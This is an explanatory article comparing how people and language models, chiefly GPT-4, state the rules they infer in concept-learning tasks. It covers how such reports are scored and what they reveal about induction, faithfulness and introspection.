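# Comparing language models' stated rules with people's introspective reports, and what prompts and incentives change

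## What a rule report is and how it can be scored

A rule report is a statement in words of the rule that a person or a language model has inferred from examples, or says it is using. Psychologists have taught people rules by example since at least the 1950s, mainly to find out which rules are easy to learn and what mistakes learners make. Language models, which are programs that learn to predict text from very large amounts of it, can now attempt the same tasks and readily state a rule when asked. How useful it is to compare their reports with people's depends on what a rule report is evidence of, and the same report can be good evidence of one thing and no evidence of another.

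In a small example, every object is a circle, a triangle or a rectangle; it is blue, green or yellow; and it is small, medium or large, which makes 27 kinds. An experimenter has a hidden rule and calls the objects that satisfy it "wudsy", an invented word. The reader sees four objects. A small green triangle and a large blue rectangle are wudsy, but a medium yellow circle and a large green circle are not. Asked what "wudsy" means, most people would probably answer "not a circle". That fits all four labels, but so does "if it is a circle, it is blue", because none of the four objects is a blue circle.

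Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, gave people a longer version of this task, with pictures in sets of one to five. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, replaced the pictures with phrases such as "medium blue rectangle" so that they could give the task to language models too.

### Propositional and first-order rules

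A propositional rule uses only an object's own features, joined by "and", "or" and "not", as in "blue or small" or "a circle and not blue". "If it is a circle, it is blue" is also propositional because it means "not a circle, or blue". A first-order rule also depends on the other objects present, as in "the only blue one" or "the same shape as a blue object". Under such a rule, the same medium green triangle can be wudsy in one set and not in the next. The name comes from first-order logic, which adds "all" and "there is" to the propositional connectives.

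A propositional rule has to get 27 cases right. For a first-order rule, a case is an object together with the other objects in its set, which gives more than 480,000 cases for sets of up to five objects, all of different kinds.

### When two rules count as the same

Two rules are truth-equivalent when they give the same label to every possible case, however they are worded. For propositional rules, anyone can check this by going through the 27 kinds of object. "Not a circle" and "triangle or rectangle" cover the same 18. When the hidden rule was "not circle", GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Loo and colleagues questioned, answered "triangle or rectangle", and they rightly counted it as a match. The two rules are equivalent only because circles, triangles and rectangles are the only shapes. If hexagons were added, only "not a circle" would cover them, so a scorer has to fix the range of objects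 before scoring.

The rule "If it is a circle, it is blue" holds for 21 kinds of object, the 18 that are not circles and the three that are blue circles. It fails only for green and yellow circles. "Rectangle or triangle" holds for just the 18 that are not circles, so the two rules disagree only about small, medium and large blue circles. GPT-4 gave this near miss in one task, and its rule matched about 93% of the labels it had seen.

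That 93% is the report's likelihood, the share of labels seen so far that the reported rule gets right. The match rate is the share of tasks in which the final reported rule is truth-equivalent to the true one. Loo and colleagues counted a final rule as truth-equivalent if its likelihood was 1.0. This is an approximation, because a rule can fit every label seen so far and still be wrong about something unseen. In the opening example, two rules fitted all four labels but disagreed about blue circles, so at least one was wrong about them. Once a learner has seen labels for *n* different kinds, 2^(27−*n*) propositional rules still fit perfectly, no two of them truth-equivalent. After 20 kinds, 128 such rules remain.

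How much harm the stand-in does depends on the type of rule. The final report in the full task is based on 24 random sets. Any one kind has about a 6% chance of never appearing in them, and the chance that three given kinds are all missing is around 1 in 5,000. For propositional rules, the stand-in should therefore rarely mislead, and when it does, it errs in the reporter's favor. It is much weaker for first-order rules, where about seventy labels represent several hundred thousand cases. People's errors show that this problem occurs in practice. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) rewrites the rules that people inferred as computer programs and finds some that reproduce every training example and the person's own answer, yet differ from the intended rule on the test case. It calls these "alternative rules" and acknowledges that they are arguably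 just as valid.

Before a report can be scored, someone has to turn its words into a definite rule. Loo and colleagues converted GPT-4's sentences into Python code. Piantadosi and colleagues also asked their participants for descriptions, but gave up analysing them because so many were ambiguous. For example, people learning "the unique tallest" or "one of the tallest" both wrote "tallest", although the two rules differ when objects tie for tallest. A match rate therefore partly measures how precisely the person or model words the rule.

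### Correct, consistent, faithful

Truth-equivalence determines only whether a report is correct. Consistency is the share of the reporter's own labels that agree with the reported rule. A report is faithful if the rule it states produced those labels.

A report can be correct, in that it states the hidden rule, and still be inconsistent with the learner's own labels. Suppose a learner has been sorting on a hunch that small things are wudsy, and has just rejected a large triangle. When the experimenter asks for the rule, the learner looks back over the right answers, sees the pattern for the first time and says "not a circle", which is the hidden rule. The report fits all the experimenter's labels, but it would make the triangle the learner rejected wudsy.

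Consistency without faithfulness is harder to spot. Another learner sorts each new object by recalling the most similar earlier one and copying its label. Every choice happens to fit "not a circle", and when asked for the rule, the learner looks over the results and gives that answer. Consistency is 100%, but the learner never applied the rule. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) raise the same possibility in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* for a model that sorts lines of text. Its labels might always fit "contains the word 'lizard'" while the model's actual rule is "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", because "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that appears in no test line. They therefore treat a correct statement of the rule as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

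A faithful report can still be wrong about the task. If blue circles are in fact wudsy, the reader who sorts by "not a circle" and says so has accurately described a mistaken rule. So a low match rate may reflect weak induction, even when the reporter describes their own rule very well.

Loo and colleagues take high consistency as evidence that the stated rule and the labels come from a common representation inside the model. They offer this as the most parsimonious reading, and it is a reasonable guess, but the learner who copies labels and then summarises them would score just as well. Showing a causal link requires changing the internal state and checking whether the labels and the report change together. The word "faithfulness" can mislead here, because Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, use it for agreement between report and behaviour,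 and call the causal link "grounding". Sherburn and colleagues also define a faithful explanation by its fit to behaviour, over a wide range of new cases.

Stating a rule and acting well tend to go together. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which tests rule learning in text games, measures the two separately and reports a rank correlation of 0.54 for models, across 48 model-task pairs, and 0.85 for people. The weaker correlation for models is consistent with some of them succeeding by retrieving examples they have seen, without inducing a rule.

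### Introspection and privileged access

Even a faithful report could be a lucky guess, so it isn't necessarily introspective. Introspection means reporting one's own mental or internal state through a process that depends on that state, and not only on evidence open to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives the example of someone who learns that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror. This isn't introspection, because anyone else in the room could have learned it the same way.

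Introspection should give people privileged access, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as being in a better position than anyone else to know one's own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with hunger. A person simply knows they are hungry, while others must infer it from expressions, words or physiological measurements. For experiments, the useful definition of privileged access is an advantage in predicting or describing oneself over an outside observer with the same evidence.

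Researchers disagree about whether introspection in a language model requires privileged access to its own states. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, think it does not. On their lighter definition, a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. They deliberately leave out privileged access because, on some accounts, people also come to know their own minds by the methods they use to understand others. The definition still excludes some self-reports. Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants, then described a creative process that included reading the poem aloud several times. It could not have done so, and Comșa and Shanahan attribute the description to mimicry of human writers. They do accept a case in which Gemini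 correctly judged its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Gemini inferred the temperature from text that the setting had shaped, so a causal process linked the state to the report.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample to the lighter definition. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them and shows them the reading. The person correctly says, "I have a fever." The lighter definition would count this as introspection, which it plainly is not. Under the paper's stricter definition, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any available to an outsider with no inside knowledge, using the same amount of computation or less. Gemini's judgement fails that requirement because anyone could read the same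 text and draw the same conclusion.

Oddly, the stricter definition makes introspection depend partly on what other people can do, since a process could stop qualifying if somebody invents an easier outside test. It is still the better guide for rule reports, because the lighter definition would count a report as introspective even if the learner had read back through their own labels and accurately described the pattern. A test of introspection most needs to exclude that case.

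Some researchers set further conditions for introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) requires that the state influence the report internally rather than through the model's own output, and that the model represent the state as its own before describing it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that privileged access is necessary but insufficient, since every computation in a model runs over its hidden states. For example, a model also reads its hidden states when it classifies a sentence as cheerful, which nobody calls introspection.

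### The outside observer

Suppose the hidden rule is "not a circle" and the reporter states it correctly. An observer who has seen the same labelled objects can state it too, without knowing anything about the reporter. The correct report shows that the reporter can do induction, but gives no reason to think the reporter looked inward. Also requiring the stated rule to fit the reporter's own labels does not solve this problem, because an observer who sees those labels can look for a rule that fits them.

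The argument applies to people as much as to models. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose a pair of stockings and then denied that its position had influenced them, though it had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that in such cases, people's explanations of their own behaviour closely matched the guesses of outside observers. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that both groups were applying the same everyday theories of why people act. This is plausible because the groups made the same mistakes. If they had only agreed on correct explanations, they could have reached them in different ways.

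An experimenter could detect introspection in cases that the shared evidence doesn't settle. In the opening example, both rules fit every label, so an observer can only guess which one the reader has adopted. The experimenter could ask the reader for the rule and, separately, have them label a blue circle. If reports predicted such labels better than observers' guesses did, over many cases, the reporters would have an advantage that couldn't have come from the examples. The requests must be separate because someone who has just said "not a circle" may reject the blue circle only to be consistent. With a model, the experimenter can use separate conversations, as Atkinson and colleagues did.

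### What a fair comparison holds equal

GPT-4 ended with a truth-equivalent rule for 44.1% of the propositional rules. Loo and colleagues found this figure hard to interpret because they had no human rate to compare it with. For a fair comparison, people and the model need the same rules, the same examples in the same order, the same visible record of past answers, and the same hints. Piantadosi and colleagues, for example, told participants that an object's label might depend on the rest of its set. A person or model without that hint has less reason to consider first-order rules.

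People and models should be asked for their rules in the same words, at the same points in the task and with the same incentives. Piantadosi and colleagues asked participants for a description after sets 5, 10 and 25, whereas GPT-4 gave a rule at every set. Their participants had to wait five seconds after a labelling mistake, which gave them a reason to label carefully but not to describe their rule carefully. Scorers should treat vague wording such as "tallest" the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. They should also count results in the same units. A model's single attempt at each rule is a different quantity from an average over about twenty people, because a few of those people may have found the rule while the rest never did.

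A test of introspection also needs a suitable observer. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model may predict itself best only because nothing else is as similar to it. The observer should therefore be a nearly identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random start. No one has a nearly identical counterpart in this sense, so an experimenter studying people has to use another person who watched the same session.

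## People learning an invented word: the 2016 rule-learning experiment

Piantadosi and colleagues wanted to know which logical operations people think with. They assumed that people learn a rule more easily if it is short when expressed in their mental vocabulary, so they expected to infer that vocabulary from which rules people found easy or hard. This required many labels but no descriptions. They also asked participants for descriptions, which are the closest human counterpart to the rules that GPT-4 later stated.

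### The task

People took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The researchers presented "wudsy" as a word in an alien language. Participants saw a set of objects, said whether each one was wudsy, and then saw the right answers. Even one mistake in a set triggered the five-second wait. Each labelled set stayed on the screen as participants worked through 25 sets, or about 75 objects. At the last set, they could still look back at the 24 earlier ones, so forgetting the examples can hardly explain a poor description at the end.

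The researchers drew the sets at random so that participants would not read them as hints, as they might with sets picked by a teacher. They chose the 108 rules by hand, from "circle" to "every other object with the same shape is blue", and prepared two sequences of sets for each rule. About 20 people completed each sequence, and 1,596 people took part in total. The median participant worked on two rules, but one person worked on 80.

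Participants labelled 78% of objects correctly, compared with 56% expected by chance. Chance here means guessing at random while calling the right proportion of objects wudsy. For example, if 30% of objects are wudsy, someone who calls a random 30% of them wudsy is right 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time. Someone who answered "not wudsy" every time would score 70% without knowing the rule.

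The average also doesn't show how many people found the rule. When Piantadosi and colleagues plotted individual participants, they saw people make mistakes for a while, apparently "get it", and then label almost perfectly. If half the participants had been perfect throughout and the other half had guessed, the average would be exactly 78%. It could also be 78% if everyone had used a slightly wrong rule. Perhaps nobody found some of the hardest rules. The accuracy figures alone are therefore not enough to calculate a match rate.

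The labels show which rules people found easy. "Circle" was easier than "circle and blue", which was easier than "circle or blue". "Blue or green", which involves only color, was also easier than "circle or blue". Some first-order rules, such as "one of the smallest", were among the easiest third. The learning model that best accounted for the labels had a wide range of logical connectives and could also use "all" and "there is".

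### One word for two rules

Participants wrote "tallest" for both "the unique tallest" and "one of the tallest", though the two rules give different labels when objects tie for tallest. In a set with a large blue circle, a large green triangle and a small yellow square, the circle and the triangle are both wudsy under "one of the tallest". Under "the unique tallest", nothing is wudsy, because no object is taller than all the others. If the triangle is removed, both rules pick out only the circle. Someone who has only the word "tallest" can therefore label the second set but not the first.

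Ties like this are common. The 27 kinds of object include nine of each size, and about 38% of random sets of one to five objects have a tie for largest, an average of nine or ten of the 25 sets. The two rules disagree about every tied object, or about 29% of all labels, so participants had plenty of chances to notice the difference.

Piantadosi and colleagues took the ambiguity as some evidence that participants did not represent the rules in natural language, since a rule held in natural language would often be underspecified. Their reasoning seems to be that people who sort ties correctly must be following something more exact than the word "tallest". This rules out the bare word, but not an exact rule in English such as "the tallest, but nothing if there's a tie", which someone could think and still write down as "tallest". The researchers also left the descriptions unanalysed, so they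 did not establish that the people who wrote "tallest" had sorted the ties correctly.

Everyday English encourages this kind of shortening, and Piantadosi and colleagues do it themselves. In their introduction, they explain that someone is "tallest" if their height is greater than everyone else's. That is the exact "unique" rule, described with a looser word.

Some participants may also have learned a neighbouring rule. The researchers warn that people may learn "one of the largest" when the true rule is "the unique largest", which would be a mistake in learning and not only in wording. But in that case, someone who sorted by the neighbouring rule from start to finish would get only about 71% of objects right, barely better than the 67% or so expected from guessing at the base rate. So this mistake can't explain why someone who was sorting almost perfectly by the end wrote "tallest".

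Participants may also have been undecided between two rules when first asked for a description, and "tallest" could be a fair summary of both. About one random sequence in eleven has no tie in the five sets before that request, and many others have only one or two. Indecision is a less convincing explanation after set 25, when nine or ten ties are on the screen.

Participants gained nothing by being precise, since they could get past the request for a description by typing one word. Experiments that vary payment could test whether it produces more usable descriptions.

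The labels on tied sets would help a lot in distinguishing these explanations. People who wrote "tallest" and sorted ties correctly had learned the right rule, whether or not they held it in words. People who consistently sorted ties by the other rule had learned that one instead, and people who wavered were probably undecided. The researchers could then ask the accurate sorters to write instructions that would let a stranger sort a tied set. Those who had only been speaking loosely should add the missing clause at once, while those whose knowledge was not in words might struggle even as they kept sorting correctly. To find out whether effort was the problem, the researchers could reward some participants for instructions a stranger can use, without mentioning ties. If participants added the missing clause for the reward alone, they had known that "tallest" was incomplete and hadn't bothered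 to say more.

Without such evidence, it seems most likely that people who sorted well were ambiguous because they used English loosely and had no reason to be precise. Both are common when people answer questions, and neither requires a rule held in some non-verbal form. The ambiguity is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion, although the conclusion may be true.

### Finding out which rule someone has adopted

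In *A logical framework to study concept-learning biases* (2021), Abriola, Tano and colleagues used new objects to find out which of two rules a person had learned. They showed 100 people boxes containing six symbols each. In the first trial, 12 boxes belonged to a category and 12 did not, and either of two rules sorted all 24 correctly. One rule was that a box in the category had both an upward arrow and a question mark, and the other was that it had a circle or a plus sign. Participants had to sort all 24 boxes without a mistake before going on to new boxes, each of which fitted only one of the rules. The "and" rule fitted the choices of 77 participants, the "or" rule fitted those of 11, and neither rule fitted those of the other 12.

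Participants wrote an explanation only after that. Almost all of them described the categories in informal versions of "and" and "or", but nine appeared to have concentrated on the boxes outside the category. This complicates the result, because negating an "and" rule produces an "or" rule. A person might think "it's out if it lacks the arrow or lacks the question mark" and accept the same boxes as someone who thinks "it needs both", so only their explanations could reveal the difference. Even if all nine had been thinking of an "or" rule, the preference for "and" would remain large.

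The same method would work for "tallest". An experimenter could hold back every tie until the participant was sorting perfectly, then show several ties before asking for a description of the rule. The experimenter would then have both the description and a record of what the person took the rule to cover.

### Guessing rules in a game

Several experiments borrow from Zendo, a table game in which players work out a hidden rule about arrangements of pieces. Bramley, Rothe and colleagues (*Grounding Compositional Hypothesis Generation in Specific Instances*, 2018) tested 30 people on ten such rules, including "there's a red" and "a blue touches a red". For each rule, participants saw one scene of coloured cones that followed it. They then built seven scenes of their own, learning each time whether the scene followed the rule, and finally picked which of eight new scenes followed it.

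Participants classified 66% of the new scenes correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They did better on scenes that broke the rule (76%) than on scenes that followed it (57%), which would fit with many of them having settled on too narrow a rule. For three of the ten rules, they did not reliably beat chance. The hardest rule was "all are blue or small", another case of people struggling with rules containing "or".

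Participants wrote down their best guess at each rule after making their predictions, but Bramley and colleagues did not analyse these guesses. They paid $7 an hour plus a bonus of up to $4 for accurate predictions, so here too people had more reason to classify scenes well than to describe the rules well. The 66% figure is weak evidence of how many people could have stated the rule, since someone with a slightly wrong rule can still classify most scenes correctly.

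*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) later analyzed the same predictions, and its results bear on whether people keep several rules in mind. In its program, a language model proposes candidate rules in English, and the program keeps a small pool of them, revising the worst after each new scene. One version treats every rule as strict, so a single counterexample eliminates it. The other allows fuzzy rules, which are sometimes wrong, so a rule can survive a counterexample and more candidates remain. On average, the strict version classified 6.55 of the eight test scenes correctly, the fuzzy version 5.35, and people 5.26. The fuzzy version also matched people's pattern of successes better, explaining 57% of the variation in their accuracy across rules and types of scene, compared with 10% for the strict version.

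If individuals reason this way, a sentence stating one strict rule leaves out part of what guided their predictions. Someone who writes "there's a red" may also have given some weight to "a red is the largest piece". But the 57% figure concerns accuracy averaged over people. Thirty people who each held a different strict rule would also produce graded averages, and Piantadosi and colleagues saw something like this in their data, where individuals improved suddenly but the average rose smoothly. The fuzzy model's success is therefore compatible with individuals being undecided between rules, but doesn't show that any of them were.

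Age also affects the rules people state. In *Active inductive inference in children and adults*, Bramley and Xu (2023) had 54 children, aged about nine on average, and 50 adults test a series of causal rules and state their guesses. The children's guesses were substantially more complex than the adults', and the children discovered simple rules less reliably. Bramley and Xu attribute this to children's less finely tuned way of constructing hypotheses, which gives them a greater variety of ideas. A human match rate will therefore depend on who takes part.

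### A human rate for stated rules

The closest substitute for the missing human figure comes from a 2011 experiment by the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and Philip Johnson-Laird. They gave 28 students a light controlled by three switches. The students tried out settings, during which they could not take notes, and then wrote in their own words when the light would come on. They did this for nine propositional rules. Two judges scored the descriptions separately and found almost the same accuracy.

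In *Reverse-Engineering of Boolean Concepts*, Kettner, Heinrich and colleagues reanalysed the results to test theories of what makes a rule difficult. The students described the rule correctly 82.5% of the time, since a baseline model that always predicts a correct answer was right in 82.5% of cases. Eight of the 28 students made no mistakes and nine made only one.

This is almost twice GPT-4's 44.1%, but the tasks are too different for the comparison to mean much. Three two-way switches have only eight settings, so a student could try them all, and then only one rule would still fit, apart from differences in wording. A student could even answer by listing the settings that turn on the light. The wudsy learner sees random examples of 27 kinds of object, which would be much harder to list, and also has to consider rules about the rest of the set. The 82.5% therefore mainly measures how well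 people remember and describe a pattern they could examine completely, and is much less informative about how often they would infer the right rule from partial evidence.

It does show that people can describe logical rules clearly enough to score. This may be partly because the description was the students' main task, and students who were unsure how to answer were instructed to be as clear as possible. "Switch one is on" also leaves less room for interpretation than "tallest". Scoring was similarly easy in *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort*, a study in which people opened safes with combinations of keys. Two coders marked the players' reported rules right or wrong and set aside only two as ambiguous.

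*The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (2013), a review by Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, reports that only 2% of the students' descriptions were the shortest possible in terms of "and", "or" and "not". Most were lists of alternatives joined by "or", and many used comparisons or numbers, such as "switches one and two are in the same position". A scorer who accepted only standard logical formulas would have marked many correct answers wrong.

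In a second experiment, this freedom of wording seemed to explain why people found a supposedly difficult rule easy. Every theory that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird considered predicted that the rule would be hard, but one participant summed it up by saying that the switches are "all on or all off". This description is short because English has the word "all", whereas a version that names each switch is much longer. That the easy rule also had a short description is slight evidence against the idea that people hold rules in a form remote from their descriptions. However, a non-verbal sense that the switches all match could also make the rule both easy to learn and easy to describe.

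The descriptions that Piantadosi and colleagues collected after set 25 could provide a direct human match rate for "wudsy". Scorers could count every ambiguous answer as wrong, then count every one as right, to get the lowest and highest possible rates. For answers such as "tallest", the participant's labels on tied sets would show which rule they had been using, but giving them credit for that rule would measure what they had learned, not what they had put into words.

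## GPT-4 on the same task: which rules it stated correctly

The 44.1% comes from the second of four experiments by Loo and colleagues, who questioned a preview version of GPT-4 in April 2024. In the first experiment, ten language models labelled objects without explaining their labels. The researchers chose GPT-4 for the second because it was among the best at labelling and had been tuned for conversation, so it would readily state a rule.

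The GPT-4 study reused rules and example sequences from the 2016 experiment. It counts 112 rules (the 2016 paper counts 108), 34 propositional and 78 first-order. Each rule came with a sequence of 25 sets of objects. At each set, GPT-4 received the correct labels for all earlier sets, wrote down a rule and then labelled the new objects. This produced 25 reports per rule, or 2,800 in total. GPT-4 wrote its final report for each rule after seeing 24 labelled sets, or about 72 objects.

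GPT-3.5 drafted the Python code for each report. The researchers then checked by hand all reports on propositional rules, all reports on 16 randomly chosen first-order rules, and the final report on each rule.

### The scores

For comparison, Loo and colleagues used the best Bayesian model from the 2016 work, which builds candidate rules from a set of logical operations and initially gives shorter rules higher probability. Each new label raises the probability of the rules that predicted it and lowers that of the others. The researchers took the most probable rule at each point as the model's "report".

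| | GPT-4, propositional | Bayesian model, propositional | GPT-4, first-order | Bayesian model, first-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 44.1% | 82.4% | 0% | 22.7% |
| Consistency | 96.3% | 90.2% | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Average likelihood | 90.1% | 95.7% | 76.6% | 88.9% |
| Correct labels in the last quarter | 93.4% | 99.4% | 68.7% | 88.1% |

The consistency and likelihood figures for first-order rules cover only the 16 hand-checked rules. People correctly labelled 93.2% of the last quarter for propositional rules and 79.2% for first-order rules.

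GPT-4 matched 15 of the 34 propositional rules, and the Bayesian model matched 28. The Bayesian model's 22.7% is harder to interpret because no whole number of rules out of 78 gives that percentage. It may be based on slightly fewer rules (17 out of 75 would fit).

The Bayesian model's score shows that the examples contained enough information for a learner with suitable concepts to find most of the propositional rules, so uninformative examples can't explain most of GPT-4's misses. The score isn't an estimate of what people would achieve, because the model's programmers gave it the logical operations in advance and fitted its settings to people's answers.

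GPT-4 also kept to its stated rules more closely than the Bayesian model did, although it found the true rule about half as often. The Bayesian model weights every candidate rule by its probability when it labels, so the less probable rules can together override the most probable one. Loo and colleagues attribute the model's inconsistency to its allowance for random noise, but this weighting probably contributes too. High consistency is therefore weak evidence of how much a learner has worked out.

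### What GPT-4 wrote

Many of GPT-4's correct answers were roundabout. For "circle or blue", it wrote "blue or (yellow or green circle)", which is equivalent because "blue" already covers blue circles. For "small and blue", it wrote "small blue (circle or rectangle or triangle)", listing every possible shape.

GPT-4 failed on other rules that look just as simple. For "blue or small", its final rule was "small (triangle or rectangle)", which got 70% of the labels right. For "circle and blue", it wrote "large and blue", which got 85% right. The Bayesian model's rule for "circle and blue" was "larger than itself", which is true of no object, but it got 91% right because few objects were blue circles.

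The experimenters' list included the same rule twice in different words, as "if it is a circle, it is blue" and "if it is not blue, it is not a circle". GPT-4 and the Bayesian model both found the rule from one sequence of examples and missed it from the other. Neither saw the experimenters' wording, so the difference must have come from the examples or, for GPT-4, from chance in its answers. When GPT-4 missed the rule, it answered "rectangle or triangle", which contradicted about five of the labels it had seen.

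GPT-4 did badly on all three rules of the "either but not both" type. Under "circle or blue, but not both", 12 of the 27 kinds of object are wudsy, but GPT-4's final rule picked out only two of them, large green circles and medium yellow circles. The other two rules were again the same rule in different words: an object is wudsy if it is a blue circle or is neither blue nor a circle. GPT-4 concluded "not medium blue and not large blue" from one sequence, which got 74% of labels right, and "green or triangle" from the other, which got 53% right. Calling every object wudsy would get about 56% right on average.

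The Bayesian model found all three easily because it has a built-in operation for "if and only if". Loo and colleagues ask whether people also think with this operation or only approximate it with "and", "or" and "not". Labels alone may not show which, because someone who thinks "blue circles, and anything that's neither" will sort perfectly without the operation.

For the first-order rules, GPT-4's final reports never mentioned the other objects in the set. This almost guaranteed failure, since a rule based only on an object's own features will usually contradict some label. After 72 labels, a typical kind of object has appeared two or three times, so GPT-4's prompt often contained labels that contradicted its rule.

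People found "one of the smallest" fairly easy to sort by. GPT-4's final answer for it was "large or (medium triangle) or (small (rectangle or triangle))", which got 35% of the labels right, so reversing every label would have scored 65%. For "the only blue circle", GPT-4 answered "small blue circle", which got 98% right. But this is another rule under which hardly anything is wudsy, so even "larger than itself", which no object can be, got 97%.

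In about 18 of the 400 reports on the hand-checked rules (4.4%), GPT-4 mentioned other objects earlier in the sequence. None of these reports stated the correct rule. In one, GPT-4 wrote that an object is wudsy if its "shape and color have been previously labeled true". This describes looking up earlier examples and copying their labels, so it could be an accurate account of how GPT-4 was sorting at that moment. If so, a scorer looking for the hidden rule would mark an accurate self-description wrong.

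Loo and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have the concepts "all" and "there is" but, like people, may not expect a sorting task to use such elaborate rules. They also suggest that listing the relevant words in the prompt might make GPT-4 use them. This is plausible, although they had already told GPT-4 in the prompt that the rule might depend on the other objects.

### How exact the 44.1% is

A wrong rule could count as a match if it was wrong only about kinds of object that never appeared. An average set contains three of the 27 kinds, so each kind has a 1 in 9 chance of appearing. The chance that a kind is missing from all 25 sets is (8/9)^25, or about 5%, so about 1.4 kinds go unseen on average. For the 24 sets behind the final report, the number is about 1.6.

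If GPT-4 stated 20 wrong rules, each wrong about just one kind, about one of the 20 would pass. In practice, most wrong rules are wrong about more than one kind. The six matches the researchers print for propositional rules hold for all 27 kinds. They could have settled the rest by running the code for each reported rule and its true rule on all 27.

The small number of rules causes much more uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for 15 successes out of 34 is about 29% to 61%. For the Bayesian model's 28 out of 34, it is 67% to 92%, so the model's lead is unlikely to be luck. For GPT-4's zero out of 78, the interval extends up to about 5%. These intervals are rough guides, since Piantadosi and colleagues chose the rules by hand and some are duplicates.

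GPT-4's answers also vary from run to run. The researchers set its temperature to 0.7 and report one run per rule, saying that each model can be tested only once on each sequence. This seems mistaken, because a model called afresh has no memory of its last attempt, unlike a person who has already learned the rule. Twenty runs per rule would have shown whether GPT-4 missed a rule every time or only sometimes.

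### What the prompt asked for

The prompt begins with the instruction to "learn the secret rule", so GPT-4 must describe the experimenters' rule. The prompt doesn't include a question about how GPT-4 decides on its own labels. A correct answer is therefore evidence of induction rather than introspection.

The researchers required GPT-4 to begin its answer with "Based on your examples, I've learned that", so the first-person wording is not evidence that it introspected. This opening also made GPT-4 state a rule almost at once, whereas a person can try out "circle or blue", find a counterexample and think again before writing anything. This may have hurt GPT-4 most on rules like "either but not both", where the obvious first guesses fail.

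The next instruction is "Make sure your rule is consistent with the labels for all objects so far." The prompt also includes three requests for brevity. These demands conflict when GPT-4 finds no short rule, because the surest way to fit all the labels is to list the objects that were wudsy. GPT-4's long strings of features look like a compromise, and they may partly reflect the consistency instruction rather than a natural way of forming rules.

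Last, the prompt asks for the rule and then for the labels of the new objects. The order matters because a language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it, including the model's own words. In symbols,

P(rule, labels | examples) = P(rule | examples) × P(labels | examples, rule).

Consistency depends on the second factor. When GPT-4 labels a blue circle, the words "not a circle" may already be in the text, so it only has to read and apply them. Its labels would still be highly consistent with the rule even if it had just made the rule up and had been sorting in some other way until then. They would probably have been just as consistent with a sensible rule that somebody else had written.

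Ordinary training could produce this behaviour, because models learn from text in which people write down a rule and then mostly apply it correctly. Jake Russin, a Brown University researcher not involved in the study, makes a related point in The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026). He says it is hard to tell whether human-like behaviour comes from shared principles or from imitation, since training rewards models for mimicking people.

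Loo and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They warn that nothing guarantees a link between a model's explanation and the process behind its answer, and cite work in which models gave plausible justifications for whatever answer they had been told to choose. They claim only that the rule and the labels probably share an underlying representation. Two results give this claim some support. GPT-4's reports fitted 90% of the labels seen for propositional rules, so it must have extracted a good deal of information from the examples before writing anything. It also labelled very well when it wrote no rule. A simple explanation would be that the same internal summary of the examples produced both the labels and the rules.

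The written rule may also have determined the labels GPT-4 gave after writing it. In that case the report was faithful, but this doesn't show that the rule was guiding GPT-4 beforehand. Someone who writes a rule on a card and then follows the card may not have been using that rule earlier. An experimenter could test whether the written rule controls the labels by replacing it with a different one just before GPT-4 labels the objects.

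People in the 2016 experiment labelled each set before describing the rule, so their description could affect only their labels for later sets. They could also remember and revise their earlier guesses, while GPT-4's prompt, as printed, included the correct labels from earlier sets but none of the rules GPT-4 had stated.

GPT-4 was also told to give a short rule that fit every label, and people in the human experiment are not known to have received similar instructions. A match rate calculated from people's old descriptions would therefore put them at a disadvantage.

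### The cost of asking

GPT-4 labelled objects less accurately when it also had to state a rule. Over the last quarter of labels, its accuracy fell from 98.7% to 93.4% for propositional rules and from 73.7% to 68.7% for first-order rules. For propositional rules, this was an increase from about 8 mistakes in 630 objects to about 42.

These figures also suggest that GPT-4 did not always sort by the kind of rule it stated. Loo and colleagues list seven propositional rules that it got wrong, with final reports that fitted between 53% and 95% of the labels. If GPT-4 had sorted by those seven reports in the first experiment, and perfectly for the other 27 rules, it would have averaged about 95%, but it averaged 98.7%. The calculation is approximate because the likelihoods cover whole sequences and the accuracy covers only their last quarter. Still, GPT-4 seems to have sorted better when it wasn't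 asked for a rule than its stated rules would have allowed. One explanation is that it could sort by patterns it couldn't put into words, but followed a poor rule once it had written one down.

The two experiments differed in more than the request for a rule. The first prompt presented the earlier right labels as GPT-4's own previous answers, while the second presented them as information from the user. Loo and colleagues list the first format among the possible reasons why GPT-4 did better in that experiment than in an earlier study by Kevin Ellis. The change of format could therefore have made GPT-4 worse at learning the rules in the second experiment, apart from any effect of having to state them. A cleaner test would keep the second format and remove only the request for a rule.

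In March 2025, the researchers returned to the same version of GPT-4 to measure how closely its probabilities matched people's answers, but could not reproduce its earlier performance. Accuracy in the last quarter of the task was still 98.7% for propositional rules, but had dropped from 73.7% to 69.3% for first-order rules. The researchers think OpenAI had probably changed the model without announcing it.

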